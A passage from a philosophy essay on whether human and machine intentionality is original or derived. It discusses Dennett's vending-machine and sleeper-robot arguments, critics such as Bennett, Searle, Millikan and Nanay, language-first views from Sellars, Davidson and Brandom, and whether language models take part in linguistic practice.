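| Haugeland | Affirms | Leaves open | Denies | Doubts |
| Fodor | Affirms | Affirms | Denies | Affirms |
| Dretske | Affirms | Affirms | Denies | Affirms |
| Dennett | Denies | Denies | Denies | Denies |

Searle thinks that content is independent of the outside world because what is in Tom's head already settles whom he remembers. On his view, Tom remembers her as the woman whose meeting with him caused this very memory. Fodor disagrees, at least about the content that connects thoughts to things, and holds that a thought is about horses because of a causal link between horses and thoughts of that type. (In the 1980s he also defended a second, "narrow" kind of content that people with identical brains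 would share.) Fred Dretske, who tried to explain content in terms of information and learning, holds that a state's content depends on the function it acquired in the creature's past. Fodor and Dretske still think that the content is determinate and doesn't depend on an interpreter.

Haugeland's position has caused some confusion. In the part of Dennett and Haugeland that Dennett wrote in his own voice, he lists Searle, Fodor and Dretske as believers in original intentionality and Haugeland as a doubter, although Haugeland spent years asking where original intentionality lies. Dennett means the belief that there is always a fact about what a person's thought means, whether or not any interpreter could discover it. Haugeland can doubt that and still hold that some content isn't borrowed from anyone.

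Dennett denies that human content is unconferred because he holds that it derives from natural selection. But natural selection has no beliefs or desires, so on a strict definition nobody's intentional states confer that content. His main disagreement with Searle and Fodor is over whether human thoughts have determinate contents that don't depend on interpretation.

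## Dennett: human intentionality is derived from natural selection

In the autumn of 1985, Dennett suggested to Fodor and some other philosophers that they begin a discussion of misrepresentation with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc as a coin. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that artifacts have only derived intentionality. This surprised Dennett, who had assumed that Fodor was on his side against Searle. Dennett later used the vending machine in a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), where he argues that our own intentionality is derived in the same way as the machine's.

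### The two-bitser

Dennett calls the machine a two-bitser, after "two bits", American slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into a state he calls Q and accepts the coin, so we might say that Q means "US quarter here". The machine sometimes makes mistakes, going into Q when someone inserts a slug (a worthless disc) or rejecting a good quarter.

But physics doesn't determine which of these events are mistakes. A slug of the right weight, size and material puts the machine into Q just as reliably as a quarter does, so we could also describe the machine as a perfectly working detector of quarters and slugs. It is a quarter detector only because the people who design, own and use it want it to accept quarters.

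Suppose someone now ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboa from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine can't distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, the machine's job changes and Q now means "quarter-balboa here", though nothing inside the machine has changed. If a tourist then inserts a US quarter, the machine enters Q by mistake.

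Dennett says that if the machine came to Panama by mistake, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would mean nothing, although people might soon notice that it was useful and start using it to accept those coins. In other cases it may be unclear whether the machine's function has changed yet. Dennett thinks that we can then describe its state either way, and that no hidden fact settles which description is correct.

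Fodor and Searle could accept all this about a vending machine, but Dennett says the same about people. Suppose we take Jones, who knows about horses, to a distant planet whose "schmorses" look just like horses but belong to a different species. When Jones sees one, he may wrongly believe that it is a horse, or rightly believe that it is a schmorse. Fodor and Searle hold that one of these descriptions of his belief must be correct, however hard it is to find out which, unless the journey has left him too confused to have either belief. Dennett regards Jones as a fancier two-bitser and doesn't think there has to be an answer.

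### The robot that protects a sleeper

A two-bitser is very limited, and a more capable machine might seem to have intentionality of its own. Dennett therefore asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after the capsule for four hundred years. You could leave it in a well-supplied building, but the building couldn't move if someone decided to run a freeway through the site. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and avoid danger.

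Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete with their robots for fuel or form alliances with them. It works out secondary goals from its ultimate goal of keeping you alive. Some of these may take a century to achieve and some may be unwise, and another robot might even persuade yours to abandon its mission. Dennett supposes that the robot can monitor and report its own internal states and would probably do well in a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

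If no artifact can have more than derived intentionality, then neither can this robot. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms, including humans, as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't look for food or run away from predators, but genes that help build bodies that can do these things tend to get copied. On this view, we are related to our genes much as the robot is to the sleeper. We can act against our genes' "interests", for example by using contraception, just as the robot can abandon its mission.

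Dennett's argument can be set out as follows:

1. What an artifact's state means depends on the job that the artifact does, and not only on what is inside it.
2. If an artifact's job leaves two interpretations of a state equally good, there is no further fact about which is correct.
3. An artifact's intentionality remains derived however capable the artifact becomes, even if it forms its own goals.
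4. Natural selection shaped human beings as survival machines for their genes, so we are artifacts in the relevant sense.
5. Therefore, human intentionality is derived, just as the robot's is.
6. Therefore, what our thoughts mean depends on more than what is inside us, and if two interpretations of a thought are equally good, there is no further fact about which is correct.

Dennett borrows the claim about capable artifacts from his opponents. He doesn't think that the robot merely imitates planning, and he argues only that anyone who thinks so must say the same about us. His opponents could therefore avoid the conclusion by granting that a sufficiently capable robot would have original intentionality. (Dretske does this by appealing to learning, and Dennett replies that natural selection can do for a species whatever learning does for an individual.)

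### What we would have to give up

The argument implies that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean. Even if a two-bitser could inspect its own workings, it wouldn't discover that Q's meaning had changed, because the change happened outside it. If our thoughts get their meaning in a similar way, we can't be sure what they mean by looking inward. Dennett finds the opposite intuition in a book on Wittgenstein by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who is sympathetic to the idea that he knows directly, rather than by forming a hypothesis, that he means addition by "plus".

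Some of Dennett's opponents had already given up this special authority. But they resist the other consequence, that there may be no deeper fact about what a thought means. Dennett illustrates it with a tribe who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have met was methane, but they know no chemistry. A visitor shows them some acetylene, a similar gas, and they call that glug too. If "glug" means methane, they have made a mistake, but if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon, they haven't. Nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions favours either interpretation. Realists about content, such as Hilary Putnam, would hold that one interpretation is correct anyway. Dennett thinks the tribe's belief is indeterminate until somebody teaches them the difference.

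Dennett finds the same indeterminacy in biology. Many animals, from fish to humans, have neural machinery that is very sensitive to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before people built churches and bridges, almost the only things with this kind of symmetry were other animals facing the viewer. On this account, the machinery's job is roughly to signal that someone is looking at you. But we can call it a predator detector, or a detector of predators, mates and rivals, and Dennett doesn't think there is a principled way to choose.

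The two consequences don't have to go together. Which twin Tom remembers depends on a past meeting that he can't verify by looking inward, but there is still a fact about which one it is. Dennett therefore can't derive indeterminacy just from the claim that meaning depends on things outside the head. He also needs to show that the outside facts, in our case facts about natural selection, often fail to settle what we mean.

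### Reasons that nobody represents

Dennett sees something odd in deriving our intentionality from genes. Genes are a textbook case of as-if intentionality, and he asks how literal intentionality could depend on metaphorical intentionality. The encyclopedia's sentence is about Napoleon because its author had beliefs about Napoleon, but genes have no beliefs to pass on. So either our intentionality doesn't come from evolution in the way an encyclopedia's comes from its author, or evolution must involve something like an author's reasons.

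Dennett attributes the reasons for an organism's traits and behaviour to the process of natural selection, not to the genes, which only benefit from it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals leave more descendants. Natural selection therefore favoured hearts for their pumping, and that is the reason animals have them, although nobody had it in mind. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the other chicks would compete with it for food, but the cuckoo presumably has no idea of this. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating".

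He also points out a similarity between selection and belief. Ann could believe that Jones was harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler was harmless, although they were the same man. Likewise, natural selection can favour an organ as a pump without favouring it as a noisemaker, although the same organ is both. In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, Dennett quotes a critic of 1868 who was scandalised by the implication that one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett accepts the implication, which allows him to end the chain of borrowed meaning with a process that represents nothing, rather than with a mind whose meaning has no explanation.

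This account doesn't show that we borrow our content, though it is an attractive explanation of how minds could arise from mindless processes. A state that is about something can usually be wrong about it, and natural selection can't be wrong about hearts. It favours a heart because of what hearts have actually done, not because of a belief about them that could be mistaken. Selection may explain why a state in a frog's brain is about flies, but the state didn't borrow that content from selection, which had no thoughts about flies to pass on.

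In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, a reply to two critics, Dennett (1993) argues that human designers differ from natural selection only in degree. Some engineers are so set in their ways that they adopt whatever solution occurs to them, and even brilliant ones can't guarantee they will think of the right one. This is a fair point about foresight. But even a dull engineer can have a belief about an alloy, such as the false belief that it won't rust, whereas natural selection has no such beliefs.

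### Whether we need evolution to find mistakes

One of those critics, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, thinks that Dennett treats two separate claims as one (*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, 1993). Bennett agrees that an animal's beliefs are not facts about the animal alone, because they depend on how it behaves, or would behave, in various environments. But it doesn't follow that the animal must derive its beliefs from the purposes of something else. He points out that people attributed beliefs and desires to one another for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution.

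Dennett brings in evolution because we need some way to identify mistakes. Suppose an animal snaps at passing flies and sometimes catches a piece of windblown bark. We can say that it always thinks it is catching a fly and is sometimes wrong, or that it always thinks it is catching something small and dark and is never wrong. Dennett would ask why natural selection favoured the snapping. If snapping was favoured because it usually provided flies, this supports the first interpretation.

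Bennett thinks we can often answer the question by looking at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If the animal also catches flies in several other ways but ignores bark it comes across elsewhere, it is evidently after flies and has made a mistake about the bark. The two-bitser does too little to give us such evidence. On Bennett's view, we may therefore need to know what its owners want before we can say it has made a mistake, but this doesn't show that we need to know what evolution "wanted" before we can say the same of an animal.

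Dennett replies that he deliberately chose a very simple device so that nobody would dispute that its errors depend on its users. He challenges his opponents to say which feature of a more complicated creature would make a different principle apply. He also doubts that Bennett's method is as objective as it seems, because one theorist may say that an animal is seeking food while another sees only a collection of separate reflexes.

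Bennett seems to have an answer to the challenge, since an animal that pursues the same thing in many different ways gives us evidence that a coin detector can't. His method won't settle every case, and he doesn't claim it will. He agrees with Dennett that when no evidence could decide between two beliefs, there is no fact about which one the animal has. He therefore accepts indeterminacy, but his criticism removes much of the reason to call our intentionality derived.

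Bennett instead uses evolution to support predictions about behavior. If we have seen an animal get food by running, swimming and climbing, we may predict that it will dig for food if it has to. This would be only a guess if its abilities had come together by coincidence. But if natural selection preserved them because they provided food, or if the animal learns from experience how to get food, we have some reason to expect it to get food in other ways too. Bennett thinks either evolution or learning can support such predictions, and an animal could in theory have one without the other.

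### Searle on the function of the heart

Searle replies more directly by denying that natural selection gives anything a function. He thinks an object is a bathtub only relative to people who use or regard it as one, and the same is true of the heart's function. The heart causes blood to circulate, but we call this its function because we value life and survival. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, he argues, we would say the heart's function was to thump.

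If functions exist only relative to observers, Dennett's argument fails, because there must be observers with minds before anything has a function, and so minds can't get their content from functions. Searle (2014) makes the general point in *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy* that consciousness creates observer-relative phenomena but is not itself observer-relative.

Dennett answers that on Searle's view, aeroplane wings really are for flying, because engineers designed them for it, but eagles' wings are not. On that view, a biologist who says that eagles' wings are adaptations for flight is no closer to the truth than one who says that they are display racks for decorative feathers, which is hard to believe. Searle could say that the first biologist knows more about causes, since flying helped eagles' ancestors to survive and display mattered less. But if he accepts that this history makes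 the first biologist's account better, he has granted most of what Dennett needs, even if he won't call flying the wings' function.

The philosopher Marcel Weber (2017), in *How objective are biological functions?*, uses an analysis in which a statement about function relates an organ to an activity, a kind of system and a goal such as survival. The statement is true or false only once someone specifies the goal. "The heart's function is to pump blood" is incomplete in the way that "Oxford is to the north" is incomplete until we say north of what. Searle is right that people choose which goal to talk about, but they don't decide whether pumping blood contributes to it.

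Even so, Searle can insist that nothing in the physical world has gone wrong when a heart stops. Animals whose hearts pumped left descendants, and this animal's heart no longer pumps. Philosophers still dispute whether this history makes the failure a malfunction and a false belief a mistake. We can learn from selection what earlier hearts did without learning why later hearts ought to do it.

### Millikan on the facts of selection

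The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks such a history is enough, even without an interpreter. Her paper *In Defense of Proper Functions* argues for defining function by history, partly because this definition covers things that can't do their job. A malformed heart that has never pumped anything still has the function of pumping, and we can't explain this by looking only at what it does now.

Dennett regards Millikan as an ally, but Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, argues that he has the order of explanation backwards. When we take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. When we take the design stance, we expect it to do what it was designed to do, as we expect a smoke alarm to sound when there is smoke. Millikan reads Dennett as holding that we must take the intentional stance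 even to work out what natural selection designed something for, whereas she thinks the intentional stance itself depends on design.

Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, where some ink marks resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You have no reason to expect the other marks to resemble the rest of Stockholm unless you think somebody drew a map. Likewise, a few sensible actions by an animal give you reason to expect more only if something has designed the animal to act sensibly. Millikan thinks natural selection does this. She adds that an animal can be well designed without being rational, since the tortoise has survived for millions of years by relying on its shell and thinking very little.

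Millikan argues similarly that poor evidence about the past doesn't make the past indeterminate. We may never find out why a trait spread among some extinct animals, but it still spread for particular reasons. Dennett's case for indeterminacy draws heavily on W. V. Quine, who argued that a person's words and beliefs depend so much on one another for their content that we can reinterpret many of them at once and still fit all the evidence. Millikan replies that natural selection has no beliefs or chains of reasoning to reinterpret in this way.

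Millikan accepts that selection leaves some questions open. A peacock's tail is an awkward compromise between flying and attracting a mate, and a signal in the brain could similarly be a compromise between two kinds of information. When a frog sees a fly, we may not be able to say whether the signal from its eye means "fly" or "food". But she thinks we can rule out "small black speck", because specks as such have never helped a frog to survive. So only some interpretations are possible, and uncertainty about one signal doesn't spread to all the others.

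This is a good reply to the idea that selection is only a matter of interpretation, but it is less clear that selection gives human thoughts the precise contents Fodor wants. No ancestor survived because of beliefs about vending machines, so the content of those beliefs must depend on learning mechanisms that evolved for more general purposes. Millikan expects these mechanisms to give most of our thoughts fairly definite contents, because evolved organs usually have fairly definite functions. She doesn't show this for any particular belief, and Dennett could still say that "glug" is one of the exceptions.

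### Nanay's objection

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, Bence Nanay (2006) argues that Dennett misunderstands how natural selection works. If we derive our intentionality from natural selection, then selection must at least help to explain why we have it. But some philosophers of biology, notably Elliott Sober, think that selection can't explain why any individual has the traits it has. Suppose that a mutation gives an animal a useful trait, which she passes on to her daughter, while the mother's brother lacks the trait and dies young. The daughter has the trait because the mutation occurred and she inherited it, not because her uncle died.

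Karen Neander, another philosopher of biology, replies that selection can help explain traits when its effects accumulate over many generations. Nanay leaves the dispute open, but he thinks it is already a problem for Dennett, whose argument requires taking Neander's side on a very controversial question.

Nanay also objects that even a partial explanation wouldn't be enough. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say the shirt derives its colour from his carefulness. When we call a computer's intentionality derived, we mean that the programmer's design is sufficient to explain the computer's function. Dennett would have to show that natural selection is likewise sufficient to explain what our minds are for.

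According to Nanay, Dennett can't use natural selection to explain function without arguing in a circle. Dennett would say that your heart is for pumping because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. This explanation works only if your heart is the same type of thing as those earlier hearts. We can't group them by function, since the function is what we want to explain. We also can't group them by structure, because a fish's heart has a different structure from ours, and a malformed heart is still a heart.

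Common descent alone is not enough to sort traits into types. An eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian come from copies of the same genes, but they are not the same type of limb. If we count only recent ancestors, we have to say how recent. The eagle's eye seems to be the same type of organ as the amphibian's eye, although their common origin is just as old. Nanay thinks the only relevant difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same job but came to favour forelimbs for a new one, so we still need to appeal to function.

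It seems Dennett could avoid this circle. We can start with a particular wing, without first deciding what type of limb it is, follow the line of copying back through, say, the last thousand generations, and ask which effects of those limbs helped their owners reproduce. For an eagle, the answer will include flying. The number of generations is somewhat arbitrary, so there will be unclear cases when a limb's function is changing, but we can choose the number without knowing the function.

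The shirt example is a better objection, because it applies even if natural selection fully explains why we have minds. We can explain where something came from without showing that it is borrowed. When a programmer intends a symbol to stand for a bishop, it stands for a bishop because of that intention, but natural selection has no intentions about what our thoughts will stand for. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours isn't.

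This contrast works best for programs whose programmers decided what each symbol would mean. Nanay notes that by 2006 some artificial systems had acquired impressive abilities without built-in routines, which made it more promising to deny that a computer's intentionality is derived. People who train a neural network usually don't assign meanings to its internal states. In that respect their work is closer to natural selection than to writing a chess program, but unlike natural selection, they know what they want the finished system to do.

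### Both derived or both original

Dennett's argument casts doubt on a common reason for treating humans and machines differently, namely that somebody made the machine for a purpose. Shepherds have bred dogs to attend to sheep, and what the shepherds wanted explains much of what a sheepdog notices. Yet hardly anyone would say that the dog sees a sheep only in the derived sense in which a map shows a river. If human purposes can shape a dog's mind without making its perceptions derived, a robot's intentionality isn't derived merely because people designed the robot. The argument doesn't show, however, that we get our content from natural selection as an encyclopedia gets its content from its authors.

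*Nano-intentionality*, a defence of intrinsic intentionality, gives a different reason to reject the symmetry. It proposes that living cells, including neurons, have a microscopic form of "aboutness" that evolution produced and that existing computers lack. The difference would then lie in what brains are made of, not in who designed them. Dennett's robot story can't refute this proposal, because the story doesn't specify what the robot's parts can do. But a defender would have to explain what the aboutness of single cells contributes to a thought about a horse.

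If we accept the symmetry, we can read it in two ways. Dennett's reading is that humans and machines both have derived intentionality, and that it is real nonetheless. But then calling an encyclopedia's intentionality derived no longer explains what the encyclopedia lacks. If a shopping list in your head and one on paper both have derived intentionality, we still want to know why only the one in your head can send you to the shop without anyone reading it.

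On the other reading, both humans and machines can have original intentionality. Our content is original in the strict sense, even where it is indeterminate, because nobody's intentional states confer it. A machine's content could be original too, if it depended on the machine's own dealings with the world and would stay the same when the machine's owners wanted something else. The two-bitser fails this test, because Q changes its meaning as soon as the franchise gives the machine a new job. The robot might pass. If it has spent two centuries avoiding floods and the sleeper's heirs then turn it into a museum exhibit, their decision doesn't change what its flood warnings are about.

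## The view that human thought derives from public language and social practice

Some philosophers look for the source of the content of human thought in the conversations through which we learn to speak, rather than in natural selection, as Dennett did. In the encyclopedia story, a printed sentence is about Napoleon because its author had thoughts about him. These philosophers reply that the author could have such thoughts only because he had learned a language from other people.

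The American philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Wilfrid Sellars debated this view in letters that they wrote in 1956 and published soon afterwards. Chisholm held that only thoughts and sentences are about things. He thought that we would still have thoughts without language, though cruder ones, but that if there were no people, a mark with the shape of the German word "Hund" would not mean dog. He concluded that sentences get their intentionality from thoughts.

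In later work, Chisholm still explains language in terms of thought. He finds it unenlightening to explain belief by reference to language in *Knowledge and Belief*, and he holds in *The Primacy of the Intentional* that the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because of the thoughts it expresses.

Sellars agreed that thoughts exist and are about things. Tsuchiya notes in *Meaning and Intentionality* that both men rejected the behaviourist idea that we can translate talk of thinking and believing into descriptions of behaviour alone. They disagreed about whether the aboutness of thoughts explains the meaning of words, or the other way round.

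The words in question are those of a public language such as English. Fodor holds that we think in an inner language, but he still sides with Chisholm because he doesn't think the inner language gets its content from English. *Three Views of Language* likewise counts Fodor's kind of theory as a version of the view that belief comes before public language.

### The myth of Jones

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars makes his case with a story about prehistoric people who can talk only about public things, such as rocks, fires and what their neighbours do. They can also talk about language, and say that a word means red or that somebody's prediction was false. But they have no words for thoughts and don't know that they have thoughts.

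A genius called Jones then notices that people act intelligently even when they are silent. One hungry man announces "Here is an edible object" and eats it, while another eats without a word. Jones proposes that a sort of inner speech goes on in both men and causes the eating and any talking. He models this inner speech on spoken language, as physicists model the molecules of a gas on small moving bodies. He adds that the likeness is limited, since inner speech involves no hidden tongue and makes no sound. But because spoken sentences are about things, he takes the inner episodes to be about things too, and he calls them thoughts.

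Jones teaches his theory to the others. When Dick reports that he is thinking it will rain, Jones applauds if Dick's behaviour fits the report and frowns if it doesn't. After enough of this, Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without observing his own behaviour. He now has private access to his thoughts through a concept that everyone shares.

In Sellars's story, thoughts cause speech, as Chisholm would expect. Sellars reverses only the order of explanation. We understand what it is for a thought to be about rain by comparing it to a sentence about rain, and Sellars insists that the "primary use" of words like "means" and "about" is for speech.

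Chisholm could answer that there were molecules before anyone had a theory of gases, and that Jones's neighbours presumably had thoughts before he told them so. Sellars's story allows this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* summarises him as holding that *knowledge* of thoughts, even our own, presupposes a language, but one might need a language to know about one's thoughts without needing it to have them. Sellars claims only that his story is compatible with our acquiring the ability to think as we learn to talk. So the myth removes one reason for treating thought as prior to language, the feeling that we must have encountered aboutness in our own minds before we could find it in words, but it doesn't show that thought depends on language.

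### Davidson on belief and error

Donald Davidson argued for that stronger claim in *Thought and Talk* (1975). His argument relies on his account of how we come to understand other people's speech. Gauker (2025), who studied under both Sellars and Davidson, describes that account in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*.

Suppose a visitor to Germany who knows no German notices that people say "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. She assumes that speakers are mostly right about their surroundings (Davidson calls this the principle of charity) and concludes that the sentence is true when it is raining near the speaker. One day, when it isn't raining, a man under an awning says "Es regnet" while his upstairs neighbour is watering her geraniums. Perhaps the sentence applies to any falling water, or perhaps the man is wrong. If everything else people say about rain suggests that he is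 wrong, the visitor will conclude that he has a false belief. Davidson thinks the idea of belief serves to explain such differences between what someone holds true and what is true.

Davidson argues that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs can be mistaken, and that we get the contrast between true and mistaken belief only by interpreting one another's speech. It follows that only a creature that interprets speech can have beliefs. He thinks we can't fully explain either language or thought without the other, so he doesn't conclude that language comes first.

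The doubtful step is the claim that a believer must understand error. Davidson defends it in a later essay, *Rational Animals* (1982), using the example of surprise. If you think there is a coin in your pocket and find none, you are surprised because you realise that your belief was false. That may be true of people, but a belief only has to be capable of being wrong, and it is a further claim that the believer must know this. Bennett's fly-catching animal, which snapped at a piece of bark but ignored bark elsewhere, seems to have made a mistake without understanding what a mistake is.

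Gauker raises a different problem. The visitor's hypothesis about "Es regnet" is already a thought about rain, so the method can't explain where her own thoughts get their content. He doubts that Davidson ever really faced that question. Davidson could reply that other people are interpreting her too, and that they all acquire contentful thoughts together. But then we need to know what they do for one another that gives their words and thoughts content.

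### Brandom's scorekeepers

Gauker complains that Sellars modelled thought on speech that people direct at themselves and so neglected conversation. Robert Brandom, who began teaching at Pittsburgh while Sellars was there, puts conversation at the centre of his account in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He belongs to the group Haugeland calls neo-pragmatists, who start from a community's norms to explain intentionality.

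On Brandom's account, someone who makes an assertion is committed to the claim and to whatever follows from it. The speaker is entitled to the claim if, roughly, they have good enough reasons for it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Everyone in the conversation tracks everyone's commitments and entitlements, including their own, and Brandom calls this keeping score.

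Suppose Paul, Mei and Ruth are planning a day on an island, and Paul says that the last ferry home leaves at six. He has read the timetable on the quay. Ruth has noticed that it is the summer timetable, and it is now October. Before Ruth speaks up, the two women keep different scores for Paul:

| | Mei's score | Ruth's score |
|---|---|---|
| What Paul has claimed | The last ferry leaves at six | The last ferry leaves at six |
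| What else he is committed to | Anyone who arrives at seven will miss it | Anyone who arrives at seven will miss it |
| Is he entitled to the claim? | Yes, he read the timetable | No, he read the wrong timetable |
| May others rely on him? | Yes | No |

Mei can now tell the hotel that the last ferry leaves at six. If the receptionist questions this, she can refer him to Paul, whose entitlement she has inherited. If Paul suggests having dinner on the island at eight and then taking the ferry home, both women will object, because the plan is incompatible with what he has said. When Ruth mentions the date, Paul has to find another reason or withdraw the claim, and if he withdraws it, Mei loses her entitlement as well.

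Brandom thinks that what Paul's sentence means is the difference it makes to such scores. He also tries to use the scores to explain what the sentence is about. Suppose Ruth knows that the last boat is the *Heron*. She can then report that Paul thinks the *Heron* leaves at six, even if he has never heard the name. She identifies the boat using her own beliefs, and describes what Paul thinks about it using his commitment. For Brandom, we need the idea of what a claim is about because people with different beliefs have to use one another's claims.

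Brandom, unusually, attributes original intentionality to the community. Unlike a map, a community of scorekeepers needs no outside reader, because its members interpret one another. The content of Paul's claim depends partly on how other people treat it, so on a strict definition his individual share of intentionality is derived.

This account can seem circular. To treat Paul as committed to something, Ruth apparently has to *believe* that he is committed to it, and her belief needs explaining as much as his does. Brandom replies that treating someone as committed can begin as a practice rather than a belief. He imagines a community that has no word for licences but treats a leaf from a particular kind of tree as a licence to enter a certain hut. Its members do this by beating anyone who goes in without showing such a leaf.

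But the people who do the beating have to notice that there is no leaf, and noticing already looks like a state that can be wrong. They can also beat the wrong person. Brandom accepts that they can, and says that a norm depends on when it would be correct to punish someone, not simply on when people do. He doesn't try to explain that correctness in non-normative terms. He may have explained how elaborate claims about ferries grow out of simpler attitudes, but the simpler attitudes seem to have some aboutness already.

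### Thinking without talking

Infants and animals are the obvious difficulty for the view that thought depends on language. A horse that expects oats at feeding time can be disappointed when there are none, even if nobody is keeping track of its commitments.

Sellars allows that babies and animals have sensations without learning any concepts. A baby may have a sensation of a red triangle without seeing that anything is red. But this concession covers only sensations, and a horse that nudges its empty bucket seems to have expected something to be in it.

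Davidson asks what exactly an animal is supposed to believe. He uses the philosopher Norman Malcolm's example of a dog barking up an oak after the cat has escaped into a nearby maple. The oak may be both the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. Does the dog think that the cat is up the oldest tree, or up the same tree as last time? Davidson thinks we have no way to choose, because the dog lacks the many other beliefs about trees that would favour one description. But this is better evidence that the dog's belief is imprecise than that it has none, since the dog is certainly wrong about where the cat is.

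Evidence also comes from people with severe aphasia, which is usually caused by a stroke and can leave an adult almost unable to produce or understand sentences. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, 2024) reviews research showing that some of these people can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about causes. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) found that three men with badly impaired grammar could still solve sums with brackets, where the order of operations matters. Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) had earlier described a man with severe aphasia who could work out that someone else would have a false belief. Brain imaging also supports a separation between language and thought, since the regions that respond to sentences respond very little to logic or sums.

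This is strong evidence that an adult can reason without using the brain's language system at the time. It refutes the view that reasoning is silently running through English sentences. It is less of a problem for Sellars, because Jones's "inner speech" was only a model. All of these patients also once had language. They learned arithmetic and chess from people who talked to them, and the studies don't show that they could have learned them otherwise. A man with aphasia who gestures in protest when his opponent moves a rook diagonally is also still keeping score, since he is tracking which moves are allowed.

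People who learned language late provide more useful evidence about whether language helps to create thoughts. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned a new sign language when it had few signs for thinking and believing. Most did badly at predicting what a person with a false belief would do, and they improved over the next two years as they learned more of these signs. The study was small, but it supports Davidson's idea that language helps us understand error. It also counts against how he uses that idea, because these adults clearly had beliefs before they learned the signs.

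None of this refutes the more modest view that language greatly extends what we can think about. A horse can expect oats, but it presumably can't expect them a week from Tuesday or worry about their price. Chisholm could agree, since he had conceded that thoughts without language would be cruder. Gauker reaches the related view that people's basic ability to cooperate through language depends on thinking in images, and that talk about meaning comes later, as a way to regulate one another's speech.

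### Taking part in the practice

If even the modest view is right, most of our thoughts depend on words we got from other people, as the schoolchild's thoughts about Napoleon do. Learning from human text then doesn't set language models apart from us. On Brandom's view people and models are closer still, because no individual's content is original, and a person or a machine can have content only by taking part in the social practice.

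Machines usually do badly on Brandom's test for whether something has made a claim. We could train a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and it might be as accurate as a human observer. But the parrot doesn't treat its squawk as a reason to conclude that the thing is coloured, or as ruling out that it is green, so by this test it hasn't made a claim. A text-only chatbot can't see the red thing, but it is good at working out what follows from the claim that it is red and what the claim excludes. If we describe Paul's mistake to a current chatbot, it can usually work out that Mei should ring the ferry company. If grasping a claim means knowing how it relates to other claims, this ability is much better evidence that a chatbot grasps claims than fluency alone is.

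In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton argues along these lines that language models already take part in linguistic practice. In his example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model lists the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The user explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and mentions the town's replica tower with a cowboy hat. It has responded to what the user said, repaired a misunderstanding and corrected its answer, and Leighton thinks these abilities are enough for participation. He doesn't think we must first settle whether the model has intentions, or whether its words are connected to the world in the right way.

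Leighton calls this a limited kind of participation. A model is "norm-sensitive", because it adjusts its output to the norms of conversation, but not "norm-responsible", because it doesn't recognise a claim as its own commitment. If a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, the model accepts the correction, but it may make the same mistake in a new conversation. Leighton concludes that it never really revised anything.

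The fact that a model starts each conversation fresh is weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't mean what it says. A man with severe amnesia may also repeat tomorrow an error we corrected today, but he still meant what he said. Developers can also give a model a record of its past conversations. Leighton replies that retrieving an old answer is different from being bound by it, and that a responsible speaker who finds two of her claims in conflict is under pressure to reconcile them. That fairly describes what we expect from people, but if a model reliably searched its earlier answers, withdrew the ones that conflicted and told the people who had relied on them, Leighton would have to explain what was still missing. He describes the gap as a difference in kind that better training won't close, yet he also confines his claims to current systems. Following a norm and being bound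 by it may well differ in kind, but we still have to examine each system to see which applies to it.

Leighton's argument also gives less support to the idea that models have original content than one might expect. He compares a model's outputs to maps and diagrams, which have content because people use them, correct them and rely on them. That content is derived, though it depends on people's active use. For original content, Brandom would require the model itself to be a scorekeeper, able to hold others to their claims and answerable for its own. Users can't make it one just by treating it as a participant. People also treat companies as having commitments, but a company has staff who can keep track of what it has promised.

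Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), suggest that there is a middle ground between full assertion and mere noise. Young children make something like assertions before they can give reasons or take responsibility for what they say. Williams and Bayne call this "proto-assertion" and think chatbots do it too. The comparison is helpful but limited. Adults correct a child partly so that she will eventually hold herself and others to the same standards, and each correction can change her a little. A user's correction usually leaves a chatbot's weights unchanged, unless the developers later include the conversation in its training.

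## How a language model's text could inherit meaning from human text

Even if a chatbot never asserts anything, its sentences may still have meaning, as the sentences on a photocopied page do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that language models are a cultural technology that, like a printing press or a library, passes on what people have already written. Lederman and Mahowald develop her suggestion into a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

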